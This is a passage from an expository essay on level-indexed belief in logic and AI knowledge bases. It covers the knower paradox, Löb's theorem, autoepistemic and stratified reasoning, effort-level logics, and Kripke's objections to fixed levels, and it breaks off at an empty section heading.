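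Numbering the levels would not help without the rule that the numbers fall from each belief to the beliefs nested inside it. Suppose the soundness schema and necessitation held for B₀ and B₁ with no restriction on the sentences. Let γ be the sentence "I do not believe at level 0 that I believe this sentence at level 1", so that γ ↔ ¬B₀ B₁ γ. If B₀ B₁ γ were true, two uses of the soundness schema would give γ, which implies that B₀ B₁ γ is false. So B₀ B₁ γ is false, which proves γ. Necessitation then gives B₁ γ, and a second use gives B₀ B₁ γ, a contradiction. The construction from the bottom level up could not begin for such an agent, because what B₀ applies to would depend on B₁ and vice versa.

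### Trusting the level below

By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusted its own beliefs about having an elder brother had to believe that it had one. The stratified agent has a similar kind of trust. T₁ contains B₀ p → p for every p in L₀, so the agent holds B₁(B₀ p → p) for each of these sentences, including the one that says it has an elder brother.

Löb's theorem would apply if both indices were the same. Löb's proof needs a sentence λ equivalent to "if I believe λ, then p", and the agent has to choose a level for "believe". If it chooses B₀, line 2 of the proof fails, because it applies the principles for B₀ to λ, and those principles do not cover sentences that contain B₀. Choosing B₁ leads to the same problem one level up. Building the theories from the bottom up confirms that no other proof can reach the false conclusion either. Suppose the agent has no elder brother and T₀ is true.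 Then T₁ is also true, even though it contains the whole soundness schema for B₀, so it cannot prove that the agent has an elder brother.

When p is a contradiction, the agent believes at level 1 that its level 0 beliefs are consistent. Gödel's theorem prevents T₀ from proving its own consistency, but it does not stop T₁ from proving that T₀ is consistent. Logicians use the term "reflection principle" for a principle that leads from "this theory proves p" to p. They have long studied towers of theories built by repeatedly adding such principles, and *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) points in particular to the work of Solomon Feferman and Lev Beklemishev.

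The agent's trust consists of infinitely many sentences, one for each p. To express it in one sentence, "everything I believe at level 0 is true", the agent would also need a truth predicate for L₀. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) makes this point about theories in general.

Other work on the knower leaves out this kind of trust. According to *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023), the paradox rests on the assumption that the knower knows its own truthfulness, and one can weaken that assumption while still holding that whatever the agent knows is true. One objection is that any agent that understands what knowledge is should also know that whatever it knows is true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) answers with a distinction between objective and subjective knowledge that Gödel drew in a lecture. Mathematicians might come to know that mathematics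 is sound, but through an argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one.

A stratified agent is in a similar position, since it can learn that level 0 is sound only from outside level 0. But Gödel's mathematicians would have evidence, whereas the agent has an axiom that its designer wrote. If T₀ contains a mistake, the four principles will not help the agent find it. The agent also has no such trust in the level at which it is currently reasoning, which becomes a problem when it has to rely on itself or a successor.

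### Restricting names or restricting axioms

A designer can block the contradiction by making it impossible for the agent to write a sentence that applies Bₙ to κ, or by allowing such sentences but giving the agent no axioms that cover them. Philosophers developed both methods mostly for necessity, but their results carry over to knowledge because Montague's two assumptions hold for both notions.

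*Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* (Laan, 2025) quotes the philosopher Paul Schweizer, who says that paradoxes like Montague's depend on a language whose names for sentences have enough structure to support arithmetic and the diagonal lemma, and on principles for the predicate that use those same names. Schweizer's *A syntactical approach to modality* (1992) presents two systems that avoid this combination. In one, a special class of names stands for sentences, and the languages form a strict hierarchy. In the simplest version, from his dissertation *A Metalinguistic Interpretation of Modality* (1989), each name is a sentence in quotation marks that the logic treats as one indivisible symbol. The language also has code numbers, and the diagonal lemma holds for those, but the principles for necessity do not use them.

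Schweizer's other system does apply the predicate to code numbers, so κ is a well-formed sentence in it, but the axioms cover only the sentences that correspond to those in the hierarchy. The dissertation calls the self-referential sentences in this system "modally inert". Both systems are equivalent to ordinary operator logic, so treating necessity as a predicate does not require giving up any modal principle.

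Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had already restricted the axioms in 1986, in work on knowledge and belief in AI. They used a single predicate K with no index and picked out a class of "regular" sentences. As Bolander defines them, formulas without K are regular, and so are combinations of regular formulas using "not", "and" and "every", and formulas that apply K to the code of a regular formula. For example, "the robot knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one" is regular. κ is not, because its K applies to d(90), which is a calculation and not the code of a sentence built up beforehand. Des Rivières and Levesque proved that Montague's principles and Thomason's are each consistent with arithmetic if only regular sentences take the place of p, by translating a first-order operator logic into predicate logic.

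Regular sentences have unwritten levels. One can make them explicit by numbering the K's from the inside out, so that K ¬K r becomes B₁ ¬B₀ r.

Bolander does not find the theorem very useful for introspective agents. In a regular sentence, K never applies to a variable, so "Bill knows everything Sue knows" is not regular. Every regular sentence has a counterpart with operators, so a designer who needs only regular sentences could have used operators from the start. Morreau and Kraus (1998), in *Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes*, enlarged the class to include some general statements, such as "the system says only what it takes to be true". But Bolander points out that their theorem, as they stated it, follows almost trivially from the earlier one, because their axioms allow an interpretation in which the new variables range over no sentences, and every statement about all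 sentences is then true by default. Morreau and Kraus did not intend this interpretation, and the model they constructed does not use it.

Explicit indices do better on this point. The sentence

∀x (B₀(x) → ¬B₀(neg(x)))

means that no two beliefs at level 0 directly contradict each other. It applies B₀ to a variable, so it has no regular counterpart, but it belongs to L₁ and the principles for B₁ cover it. The construction from the bottom also makes it true, so a designer can safely add it to T₁.

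Johannes Stern returned to names without structure in *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* (2014). Because these names are harmless, he does not have to restrict the axioms, and the soundness schema and necessitation hold for every sentence of his language. The proof uses possible situations. It starts with an arbitrary guess about which sentences the predicate applies to in each situation, then revises the guess in rounds. After each round, the predicate applies to a sentence in a given situation if, in the previous round, the sentence was true in every situation possible from there.

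The truth value of "It will rain" does not depend on the initial guess. The truth value of "'It will rain' is necessary" depends on it only until the first revisions are done, and a sentence that quotes this one needs another round. Laan explains that a sentence with n layers of quotation marks has its final truth value by round n + 2, whatever the initial guess was. The layers of quotation marks serve as levels, and each layer settles after the one inside it. For a wide class of operator logics, the resulting models satisfy exactly the translated theorems of the logic.

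One of Laan's two objections to blocking paradox through the names concerns beliefs about particular things, such as believing of a certain block that it is on the floor. Expressing these beliefs requires a predicate Sat that relates a formula with a gap, such as "x is on the floor", to an object that fills the gap. Let a name the formula ¬Sat(x, x). By the soundness schema for Sat, if Sat(a, a) then ¬Sat(a, a). Hence ¬Sat(a, a), and necessitation gives Sat(a, a). This is Montague's contradiction without arithmetic or the diagonal lemma, so removing the structure of the names doesn't prevent it. Indices still prevent it, because the principles for Sat₀ don't cover formulas that contain Sat₀, such as ¬Sat₀(x, x).

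The other objection is that a name without structure is hardly the name of a sentence. With such names, a theory cannot express how many letters a sentence has, or what results from replacing one word in it with another. Stern's aim was more modest than this objection suggests. According to Laan, Stern wanted to show how one could treat modality as a predicate, and he himself thinks a proper treatment needs diagonal sentences. The objection is still strong for AI, because a program that edits its beliefs as text needs structured names for them. Its designer therefore has to restrict the axioms instead.

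### The charge that the restriction is ad hoc

People who say "I believe" do not have a level index in mind. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke and others, Nicolai and Stern call typing restrictions "hardly satisfactory" because theories that ban self-reference do not fit the way people talk. One may also suspect that the axioms exclude κ only because it leads to a contradiction.

Schweizer replies that nested operators are implicitly hierarchical, since an operator can apply only to a sentence that is already complete. Operator logic therefore never contained an instance of the soundness schema for anything like κ. Extending the schema to κ adds a new axiom rather than merely translating an old principle into new notation, and Schweizer traces Montague's contradiction to axioms of that kind.

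Schweizer's reply is a good answer to anyone who took Montague's theorem as a reason to go back to operators, since operators have the same restriction built in. Stern's book, *Toward predicate approaches to modality* (2015), makes the related argument that if Montague's theorem counted against a necessity predicate, Tarski's theorem would count equally against a truth predicate, and hardly anyone thinks it does. But Schweizer's reply is less convincing to people who wanted predicates for the general statements that operators cannot express, because they don't see a sentence's absence from operator logic as a reason to exclude it.

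Building the levels from the bottom up gives a better reason to accept the soundness schema for Bₙ, because the schema covers the sentences whose truth values are settled before Bₙ has an interpretation. This reason doesn't depend on κ, but it also doesn't show that all the other instances are dangerous. An agent could safely believe at level 0 "if I believe at level 0 that it will rain, then I believe at level 0 that it will rain", but the range principle rules this out along with κ. Bolander tries to exclude less by mapping which sentences refer to which and looking for cycles. Levels are sufficient for consistency but not necessary, since *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) gives a consistent theory of knowledge and truth without them.

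The complaint about ordinary speech matters most to someone who wants to explain what English speakers mean by "believe". The designer of a knowledge base chooses its language, and a program can work out the smallest index for each sentence from the belief symbols already in it.

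## How have levels been built into AI systems that reason from a knowledge base?

Levels came into knowledge bases mainly through systems that draw conclusions from the absence of a belief. Suppose such a system believes that Tweety is a bird and has no belief that Tweety cannot fly. It concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion when it learns that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic.

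### Autoepistemic logic

Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, treated this as the reasoning of an ideally rational agent that reflects on its own beliefs. The resulting autoepistemic logic is propositional logic with a single belief operator, which has no index. (Moore writes it L, but B will do here.) The rule about birds becomes

bird ∧ ¬B ¬flies → flies

This does not mean that most birds fly. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński point out in *Reiter’s Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that such a rule can be false even if 95% of birds fly, because one flightless bird that the agent has no information about is enough to make it false.

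The agent starts from a set of premises T. Its beliefs E form a stable set if E contains exactly the sentences that follow by propositional logic from

- the premises in T,
- B p for every p in E, and
- ¬B p for every p not in E.

E appears on both sides of this definition, so one cannot compute it directly from T. One has to guess a set, work out what follows, and check that the result matches the guess. An agent with a stable set has complete and correct beliefs about its own beliefs, which no consistent agent can have if it can form the diagonal sentence δ. Propositional logic has no codes and so no diagonal lemma, but a designer can reintroduce a similar problem through the premises.

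A theory whose only premise is ¬B p → p, "if I do not believe p, then p", has no stable set E. This premise is half of the equivalence between δ and ¬B δ. If p is not in E, then ¬B p is, and p follows from the premise, so p must be in E. If p is in E, then so is B p, which makes the "if" part of the premise false, so p no longer follows and cannot be in E.

The premise B p → p, "if I believe p, then p", has two stable sets. If the guessed set E contains p, it also contains B p, and p follows from the premise, which confirms the guess. If E does not contain p, it contains ¬B p, and p cannot be derived from the premise, so this guess is confirmed too. In the first case the agent believes p only because it believes p. Niemelä and Rintanen, in *On the Impact of Stratification on the Complexity of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, add the premise ¬B p → q, so that the choice affects other beliefs as well.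 One stable set then contains p but not q, and the other contains q but not p.

B p → p is an instance of the soundness schema. Löb's theorem does not force the autoepistemic agent to believe p, because the agent's language cannot construct the sentence λ that the proof uses. Every stable set contains the whole soundness schema. If p is in the set, B p → p follows from p, and if p is not in the set, it follows from ¬B p. The schema is harmless when it follows from the agent's self-knowledge in this way, but using it as a premise lets a belief support itself.

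*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) traces the special difficulty of reasoning about one's own beliefs to an old puzzle. "It will rain, but he doesn't believe it" is a good sentence, while "it will rain, but I don't believe it" is very odd. Autoepistemic logic reproduces the oddity, because an agent that believes r ∧ ¬B r believes r, so it also believes B r, which contradicts ¬B r.

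### Gelfond's layers

Gelfond's *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* (1987) showed how to exclude both loops by sorting the premises into layers. Each premise has a list of conditions and a conclusion made up of atoms, which are sentences with no logical structure, such as "it will rain". The bottom layer does not mention belief. If an atom p appears in a premise's conclusion, p may not occur in any layer below that premise, and beliefs about p may occur only in layers above it. So when a premise depends on whether the agent believes p, every premise that could establish p is in a lower layer.

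The premises ¬B p → p and B p → p cannot satisfy this rule. Each concludes p in its own layer, so B p would have to be in a layer above the premise that contains it.

The robot with the blocks illustrates how the layers work. Here a means "someone has added a striped block", s means "the striped block is on another block", f means "the striped block is on the floor", and h means "the gripper has to reach down to the floor".

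| Layer | Premise | What the robot adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a |
| 1 | a ∧ ¬B s → f | ¬B s, because s does not follow from layer 0, and then f |
| 2 | B f → h | B f, because f follows from layer 1, and then h |

If someone tells the robot that the striped block is on another block, s joins layer 0. The robot then adds B s instead of ¬B s, and f and h no longer follow.

Gelfond proved that every consistent stratified theory has exactly one stable set. An important step in the proof is that higher layers never yield new conclusions about atoms that lower layers have settled, so the robot never has to take back ¬B s after finishing layer 0. The typed belief theory is safe for the same reason. But Gelfond's layers sort the premises and don't limit what a belief can be about. The robot's stable set contains f, B f, B B f and so on, all with the same operator. The method needs explicit premises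 that someone can sort, which a language model does not supply.

Many programmers had already been using stratified beliefs without calling them that. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, "not p" succeeds when the search for a proof of p fails. Gelfond showed that if "not p" is read as ¬B p, a stratified program gives the same answers as the corresponding autoepistemic theory. Prolog's search procedure can therefore do the reasoning for a broad class of these theories. Gelfond and Przymusinska later extended the results on stable sets to theories with infinitely many premises. *Splitting an operator*, by Vennekens, Gilis and Denecker, gave a general account of when a theory's models can be built layer by layer.

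### Konolige's ordered bodies of evidence

Konolige (1988), in *Hierarchic Autoepistemic Theories for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, divided an agent's information into ordered subtheories, each representing a body of evidence. Appelt and Konolige, in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, define one belief operator for each subtheory, with an index that identifies the subtheory. Under their definition, each subtheory inherits the ordinary sentences of those below it, and its premises may depend on what those lower subtheories contain or lack.

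A premise may also depend on what its own subtheory contains, but not on what it lacks. This excludes ¬B p → p. It allows "if this subtheory contains p, then p", but p is still left out because Konolige uses the smallest sets of sentences that meet the conditions. There is always exactly one such solution.

In Appelt and Konolige's version of the Tweety example, the order also decides which rule wins.

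| Subtheory | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tweety is a penguin and a bird | No information about flying |
| 1 | If Tweety is a penguin, and subtheory 0 does not contain "Tweety flies", then Tweety does not fly | Tweety does not fly |
| 2 | If Tweety is a bird, and subtheory 1 does not contain "Tweety does not fly", then Tweety flies | The rule does not apply, and the subtheory inherits "Tweety does not fly" |

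The more specific rule takes priority because it is in a lower subtheory. Moore's logic has no such order, so a designer has to write the priority into the rules, for instance by adding "and Tweety is not a penguin" to the rule about birds.

Appelt and Konolige used this design in a system that plans what to say. Raymond Perrault's earlier theory of communication had the awkward consequence that a speaker with no opinion about a claim could come to believe it just by asserting it. In the hierarchic version, subtheory 0 holds the evidence about what the speaker and hearer think, and subtheory 1 holds the rules about what an utterance normally makes people believe. An agent accepts the claim only if subtheory 0 contains no evidence against believing it. An assertion can then change the hearer's mind without convincing the speaker.

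In *Ordered Epistemic Logic*, Vlaeminck, Vennekens and colleagues developed Konolige's idea and allowed a theory to refer only to theories strictly below it. Suppose a lower theory has no information about R, and a higher one contains the premise "if R is known in the lower theory, then R". An agent with these two theories has exactly one set of beliefs, which leaves R open. If a single belief operator B replaces the separate operators for each theory, the premise becomes B R → R, and the agent's belief in R can again be supported solely by that same belief.

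Their practical example is a hospital that assigns patients to rooms during building work. The builder's knowledge base lists some rooms that will be available and some that will not, but has no information about the rest. A program that searches for any schedule consistent with this information might treat an unlisted room as free. The hospital's theory avoids this by counting a room as available only if the builder's theory entails that it is. In a second version of the logic, higher theories do not inherit what lower ones contain, so the hospital can consult a builder and a cleaning company that contradict each other.

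### What stratification does to the cost of reasoning

Niemelä and Rintanen identify two reasons why autoepistemic reasoning takes so much computation. The agent must work out what follows from its premises in ordinary propositional logic, and all known methods for this take exponential time in the worst case. It must also search for a stable set, and there may be a great many candidates. Together these make deciding whether some stable set contains a given sentence complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Σ₂ᵖ is one step above NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For a problem this hard, even checking a single guess can require solving a problem as hard as any in NP.

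Stratification removes the search because Niemelä and Rintanen's algorithm can work through the layers from the bottom up without backtracking. At each layer, it tests each premise's conditions about belief against what it has derived so far. It drops the premise if the conditions fail; otherwise it deletes the conditions and keeps the rest as an ordinary sentence. After the top layer, the sentences it has kept contain no B and determine everything the agent believes. In propositional logic, the number of tests grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, but the tests can still be hard, so the problem remains at least as hard as ordinary propositional reasoning.

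The gain is clearest for very simple premises, such as those of the form ¬B p → q where p and q are atoms. Wiktor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński showed that, without stratification, deciding whether a stable set exists is NP-complete. When the premises are stratified, Niemelä and Rintanen's method finds what the agent believes in time proportional to the size of the theory. For a wider class of premises that allows some negation and disjunction, this takes quadratic time.

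A program can also check whether premises of these simple kinds are stratified. It draws an arrow from each atom in a premise's conclusion to each atom in its conditions, and marks the arrows that lead to an atom inside B. The premises are stratified if their conclusions are jointly consistent and no cycle contains a marked arrow. Bolander uses a similar idea to search for cycles among sentences that refer to one another.

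Rules that look circular can pass this test once particular times replace their variables. Niemelä and Rintanen tried this on a standard puzzle in which someone loads a gun, waits and shoots. One rule says that a fact remains true after an action unless the agent believes the action is an exception. The general rules are not stratified, because facts depend on beliefs about exceptions and exceptions depend on facts. But the 49 premises about particular times are stratified, because no chain of causes returns to an earlier time. On an early 1990s workstation, their program sorted the premises in 0.39 seconds and drew the conclusions in 0.12 seconds.

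The restriction also excludes theories that some designers want. Suppose that Republicans not known to be pacifists are hawks, that Quakers not known to be hawks are pacifists, and that Rick is both a Republican and a Quaker. Each rule depends on whether the other's conclusion is known, so the two cannot be stratified. Rick is a hawk in one stable set and a pacifist in the other, and Niemelä and Rintanen think these two sets capture the situation well. Denecker and colleagues doubt that either conclusion is rational. We know beforehand that at least one of the rules is wrong about such a person, so it seems better to apply neither.

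An ordered theory with both rules above a common base concludes that Rick is both, which is a contradiction. Vlaeminck and colleagues consider this a useful signal that the designer should decide which rule has priority. That signal is less useful to a system that must act before anyone can repair its rules.

### Effort levels

Even a stratified autoepistemic agent believes every logical consequence of its premises, so stratification does not remove the computation that propositional reasoning requires. Lakemeyer and Levesque limit that reasoning. Their 2020 logic covered only beliefs about the world, and their 2026 logic adds beliefs about beliefs. The index on the belief operator B is an effort level, which is the number of rounds of reasoning.

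The agent in the earlier example has stored that it will rain (r) if the wind is westerly (w), and also that it will rain if the wind is not westerly. In standard possible situations, r is true whenever both stored sentences are, so the agent would believe r at once. Lakemeyer and Levesque add situations in which an atom can have a third value, written *, which supports both the atom and its negation. A situation where w has the value * and r is false supports both stored sentences but not r.

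Let e₀ be the set of all situations that support the knowledge base. At effort level 0, the agent believes whatever every situation in e₀ supports, so it does not believe r. One round of reasoning discards the situations that depend on the third value, *. Specifically, it discards a situation s if some atom has the value * in every situation in the set that rules out at least everything s rules out. In this example, the only way to rule out rain is to give w the value *, so the round discards every situation that rules out rain. All the situations in the remaining set, e₁, support r, so the agent believes r at effort level 1. Further rounds give e₂, e₃ and so on.

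Each round has the same effect as applying the resolution rule once to every suitable pair of stored sentences. Resolution derives "b or d" from "x or b" and "not x or d". The agent's beliefs about the world all follow from its knowledge base, and it reaches every consequence of that knowledge base at some effort level.

For nested beliefs, the logic needs a rule for evaluating Bⱼ α inside a belief at effort level k:

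- If j is at most k, Bⱼ α has support when every situation in eⱼ supports α, and ¬Bⱼ α has support when at least one situation in eⱼ does not.
- If j is greater than k, the agent has not done the work that would produce eⱼ. It can tell only that eⱼ will be some subset of eₖ. So Bⱼ α has support when α has support throughout every subset of eₖ, and ¬Bⱼ α has support when every subset contains a situation that does not support α.

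By the rule, B₁(r ∧ ¬B₀ r) is true if every situation in e₁ supports both r and ¬B₀ r. Every situation in e₁ does support r. The inner belief has a lower index, so the truth of ¬B₀ r depends on e₀, which contains a situation that does not support r. Both parts therefore hold, and the sentence is true. B₁(r ∧ ¬B₁ r), the odd sentence from Moore's puzzle, is false because ¬B₁ r requires a situation in e₁ that does not support r, and there is none.

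At effort level 0, the agent has no belief about whether it believes r at level 1, so it believes neither B₁ r nor ¬B₁ r. Believing B₁ r would require r to have support throughout every subset of e₀, but r lacks support throughout e₀, which is a subset of itself. Believing ¬B₁ r would require every subset to contain a situation without support for r, but the empty set contains no situations. The agent does not believe B₁ r ∨ ¬B₁ r either, although this is a logical truth, because it has support for neither half. Lakemeyer and Levesque admit that this is surprising.

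In general, the agent knows what it believes and does not believe at its current effort level and at every lower one. If it believes α now, it believes that it will still believe α after more effort, but if it doesn't, it has no view on whether more effort would change that. In their 2013 logic, Lakemeyer and Levesque assumed that an agent at effort level 0 knows what it would believe at level 8. They now think that assumption was much too strong.

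Because the empty set is always among the subsets, the agent never rules out that it will believe a given sentence after more effort, even a contradiction. (Lakemeyer and Levesque state this without exception, but it fails if eₖ is already empty, since the agent then believes everything.) They tried to assure the agent that its beliefs are consistent by requiring e₀ and each subset to contain at least one ordinary situation with no third values. If the knowledge base implies ψ, every ordinary situation in e₀ makes ψ true, so every permitted subset contains a situation that does not support ¬ψ. The agent therefore believes, at effort level 0, that it will not believe ¬ψ at effort level 1. It believes this only if the knowledge base implies ψ, so checking for that belief would be a test for logical consequence. Believing in their own consistency led the agents in Löb's theorem to contradiction,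 but here it leads to full logical reasoning with no effort, and the logic loses its computational advantage.

Without that requirement, deciding whether an agent with a given knowledge base believes α at effort level k takes time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base. The theorem assumes that the knowledge base

- does not mention beliefs, and
- is a list of clauses, each an "or" of atoms and negated atoms, and each small compared with the whole.

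It also treats k and the length of α as fixed. The number of clauses can roughly square in a single round, so the guarantee soon weakens as k grows.

The procedure works from the inside out. If j is at most k, it replaces Bⱼ β with "true" or "false", depending on whether the agent believes β at effort level j. If j is greater than k, it replaces Bⱼ β with "true" if the agent believes β at effort level k, and otherwise with a new atom. For example, if the agent does not believe r at effort level 0, B₁(r ∧ ¬B₀ r) becomes B₁(r ∧ ¬false), which is true exactly when the agent believes r at effort level 1. In B₀(B₁ r ∨ ¬B₁ r), the two occurrences of B₁ r become two different new atoms, so the formula inside B₀ is no longer a logical truth.

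### Why higher indices cause no paradox here

The formula B₀ B₁ r refers to a higher index from a lower one, which the typed belief theory forbids. It is safe in Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic because the language is propositional and, like Moore's, has no diagonal sentences. Whatever the indices are, the rule for evaluating beliefs works inward until it reaches atoms, so every sentence has a definite truth value for each set e₀ and each ordinary situation. No contradiction can therefore follow from the laws of the logic.

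The loops of autoepistemic logic cannot arise either, because they need premises about belief, and this knowledge base has none. For the same reason, the agent cannot store the rule that Tweety flies unless the agent believes otherwise.

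## What can a stratified believer not say about its own beliefs?

Unlike Lakemeyer and Levesque's agent, an agent with typed belief predicates can store rules about its own beliefs. But it cannot make a claim about all its levels of belief at once, such as "None of my beliefs, at any level, is mistaken."

It can make this claim about any single level if it has a truth predicate Trueₙ for the sentences of Lₙ. At level n + 1, it can then believe

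∀x (Bₙ(x) → Trueₙ(x))

which means that everything it believes at level n is true. Each theory contains the ones below it, so the belief covers the lower levels too. But it does not cover level n + 1, where the agent holds it. A claim about every level would need an index higher than every number. The opposite claim, "at least one of my beliefs, at some level, is mistaken", has no level either, so the agent cannot even admit in general that it is fallible.

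The designer can prove from outside that every theory Tₙ is true, using a language above all of the agent's languages.

The agent can at least state a weaker claim, that no Tₙ proves a contradiction. L₀ contains a sentence with this meaning because arithmetic can define "Tₙ proves x" with n as an ordinary variable, as it did for T₀. The sentence is true, but the agent does not believe it at any level. If T₅ proved it, for instance, T₅ would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Arithmetic cannot define truth in the same way, so the agent cannot use this method to state that none of its beliefs is mistaken.

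### Levels above all the finite ones

*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) describes the same gap for truth. We can assert that snow is white, that this assertion is true, that the second assertion is true, and so on, with a higher index each time. To assert that every sentence in this series is true, we need a language above all the finite levels.

Such a language is easy to add. Let L_ω contain every sentence of every Lₙ, and let T_ω contain every theorem of every Tₙ. Here ω is the first ordinal after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The new predicate B_ω applies to the theorems of T_ω. With a truth predicate for L_ω as well, the agent can believe at level ω + 1 that everything it believes at any finite level is true. The earlier consistency proof also works for the new levels.

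The new belief does not cover level ω + 1 itself. A designer can add more levels, then a level ω·2 above all of those, and each new level lets the agent talk about everything below it. But there is no last ordinal, so no level can contain a sentence about all levels.

A machine's levels have to stop even sooner. *Kripke's outline of a theory of truth*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, points out that ordinals are set-theoretic objects that one cannot simply plug into formulas. A program needs a finite expression for each one, such as "ω·2 + 1", and any system of expressions that a program can recognise and compare names only ordinals below some limit. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how far the agent's levels go. Kripke complained in 1975 that the literature had defined Tarski's hierarchy only for finite levels. He thought that level ω was manageable but that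 the technical problems became more and more serious above it.

Levels are at least safe when a program can list their ordering and the ordering contains no endless descent. For any such ordering, *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that there are true theories, one for each position, in which each theory contains the soundness schema for all those below it.

### A variable in place of the index

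A designer could also state the claim as the schema Bₙ p → p, for every n and every p in Lₙ. The agent believes each instance at some level, since Tₙ₊₁ contains the instances about Bₙ. Each proof uses only finitely many instances, so the agent can trust whichever lower levels the proof requires.

However, no level contains all the instances, and an agent cannot use a schema as a condition. In Nicolai and Stern's collection *Modes of Truth* (2021), Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi discuss Hartry Field's example of someone who has forgotten the details of a report on the 2004 US election but can still say that if everything in the report is true, then the election was stolen. A robot might similarly need the rule "if none of my beliefs is mistaken, the aisle is clear", but the schema does not provide a sentence to put after "if".

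To get a single sentence, the designer can turn the index into an ordinary argument and write B(n, x) for "I believe x at level n". The quantifier "for every n" is then grammatical. But the diagonal lemma now provides a sentence υ that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence at any level":

υ ↔ ¬∃n B(n, ⌜υ⌝)

If both the soundness schema and necessitation cover υ, the knower paradox follows as before, with "I believe x at some level" in place of K(x).

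The designer can prevent this by excluding sentences with a variable index from the range of every B(n, x). The agent can then write "none of my beliefs, at any level, is mistaken", but cannot believe that sentence at any numbered level. In effect, such sentences belong to a further level above the numbered ones.

Quantifying over all finite levels also causes problems in some theories with a single truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern, 2017) discusses Vann McGee's sentence γ, which amounts to "putting 'it is true that' in front of this sentence some number of times produces an untruth". These theories prove γ. They also prove that γ is true, that it is true that γ is true, and so on for each number of repetitions. But γ implies that at least one sentence in this series is untrue.

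Such a theory is called ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves for each number separately that the number has some property, and also proves that some number lacks it. The theory may still be free of contradiction, but it cannot be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Stern derives McGee's result from Löb's theorem.

### Letting context choose the index

Burge (1979), in *Semantical Paradox*, treats "true" as an indexical word, like "now", whose application depends on the context of use. English then needs only one word, and the context determines its index. Kripke sketches a similar reply in defense of Tarski's hierarchy and tentatively traces that reply to Charles Parsons. On this view, the index rises each time a speaker reflects on what came before.

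The same idea works for "believe". An agent considers "I do not believe this sentence", finds that the sentence is not among its beliefs, and concludes that it does not believe it. The conclusion seems to repeat the original sentence, but the index on "believe" is now n + 1 instead of n. This partly answers the complaint that people who say "I believe" have no index in mind, because a speaker can use "believe" without knowing its index, just as someone can say "now" without knowing the time.

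Murzi and Rossi argue that theories of this kind preserve everyday reasoning without giving up classical logic. For example, if everything Lois said yesterday is untrue, and she said yesterday that grass is red, we should be able to conclude that grass is not red. Their rules for "true" allow this if the context can shift from one line of the argument to the next. *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates* (Glanzberg, 2018) also defends hierarchies. Glanzberg thinks philosophers too often take the faults of hierarchies for granted.

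The gap returns with the sentence "in no context do I believe this sentence". If "no context" covers every context, the proof about υ works again with contexts in place of levels. A defender of the view can reply that no use of "every context" covers them all, but that reply also limits what can be expressed in the theory about its own subject.

In a machine, some program has to choose the index that context would otherwise determine. This is easy when all the belief symbols in a sentence are explicit, but much harder when the sentence only describes the sentences it is about, as with "everything Lois said yesterday."

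### Nixon, Dean and two logs

Kripke's main objection to fixed levels concerns sentences of this sort. In his example, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about it is false. Each means to include the other's remark. With fixed levels, a remark can be about only lower-level remarks, so at most one of the two can include the other.

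Two software agents in a warehouse, a planner and an inspector, could get into the same position. Each keeps a log of judgements about where the blocks are. At the end of the day, the planner adds "every entry in the inspector's log is mistaken", and the inspector adds "every entry in the planner's log is mistaken". Whether these two entries are true, and which levels they need, depends on the entries about blocks.

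| Correct entries about blocks | Planner's sweeping entry | Inspector's sweeping entry |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the inspector's log | False, level 1 | True, level 2 |
| Only in the planner's log | True, level 2 | False, level 1 |
| In both logs | False, level 1 | False, level 1 |
| In neither log | Not settled | Not settled |

In the first row, any correct entry the inspector made about a block makes the planner's sweeping entry false. All the planner's entries are then mistaken, including the sweeping one, so the inspector's sweeping entry is true. That entry needs the higher level because its truth depends on the planner's sweeping entry being false. In the second row, the roles are reversed. In the last row, exactly one of the sweeping entries must be true, but nothing determines which. Kripke calls sentences like these ungrounded, because tracing what their truth depends on never leads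 to sentences that do not mention truth or falsity.

To choose the right level, the planner would have to know what is in the inspector's log and where the blocks are, and it may know neither. Picking a very high index, such as 1,000, doesn't help if the inspector does the same. Even when only one agent judges the other, the entries it judges may be about a third agent's log, and so on. Kripke concludes that a statement should be able to "seek its own level", depending on what the other speaker has said.

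A designer could use timestamps as levels and let each entry cover only earlier entries. Every entry would then have a definite level. The later sweeping entry would cover the earlier one, but the earlier one would not cover it in return, even when the facts about the blocks determine whether each is true.

If the levels of statements are not fixed in advance, a statement can turn out to have no consistent truth value. Suppose the planner's log contains only the entry "most of the inspector's entries are mistaken". The inspector has made five entries, of which two about blocks are correct, two are mistaken, and the fifth is "everything in the planner's log is correct". If the planner's entry is true, the inspector's fifth entry is correct, so only two of the five are mistaken and the planner's entry is false. If the planner's entry is false, the fifth entry is mistaken, so three of the five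 are mistaken and the planner's entry is true.

Kripke's version of this story is about Nixon and a man called Jones. There would be no paradox if one more of the inspector's entries about blocks had been correct. Because the paradox depends on facts like this, Kripke thinks no test of a sentence's form or meaning can remove the paradoxical cases and keep the harmless ones. Fixed levels remove the risk of paradox, but they also prevent a statement from having whatever level it needs. Kripke's own theory leaves the risk in place and gives some sentences no truth value.

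### Why the levels need a bottom

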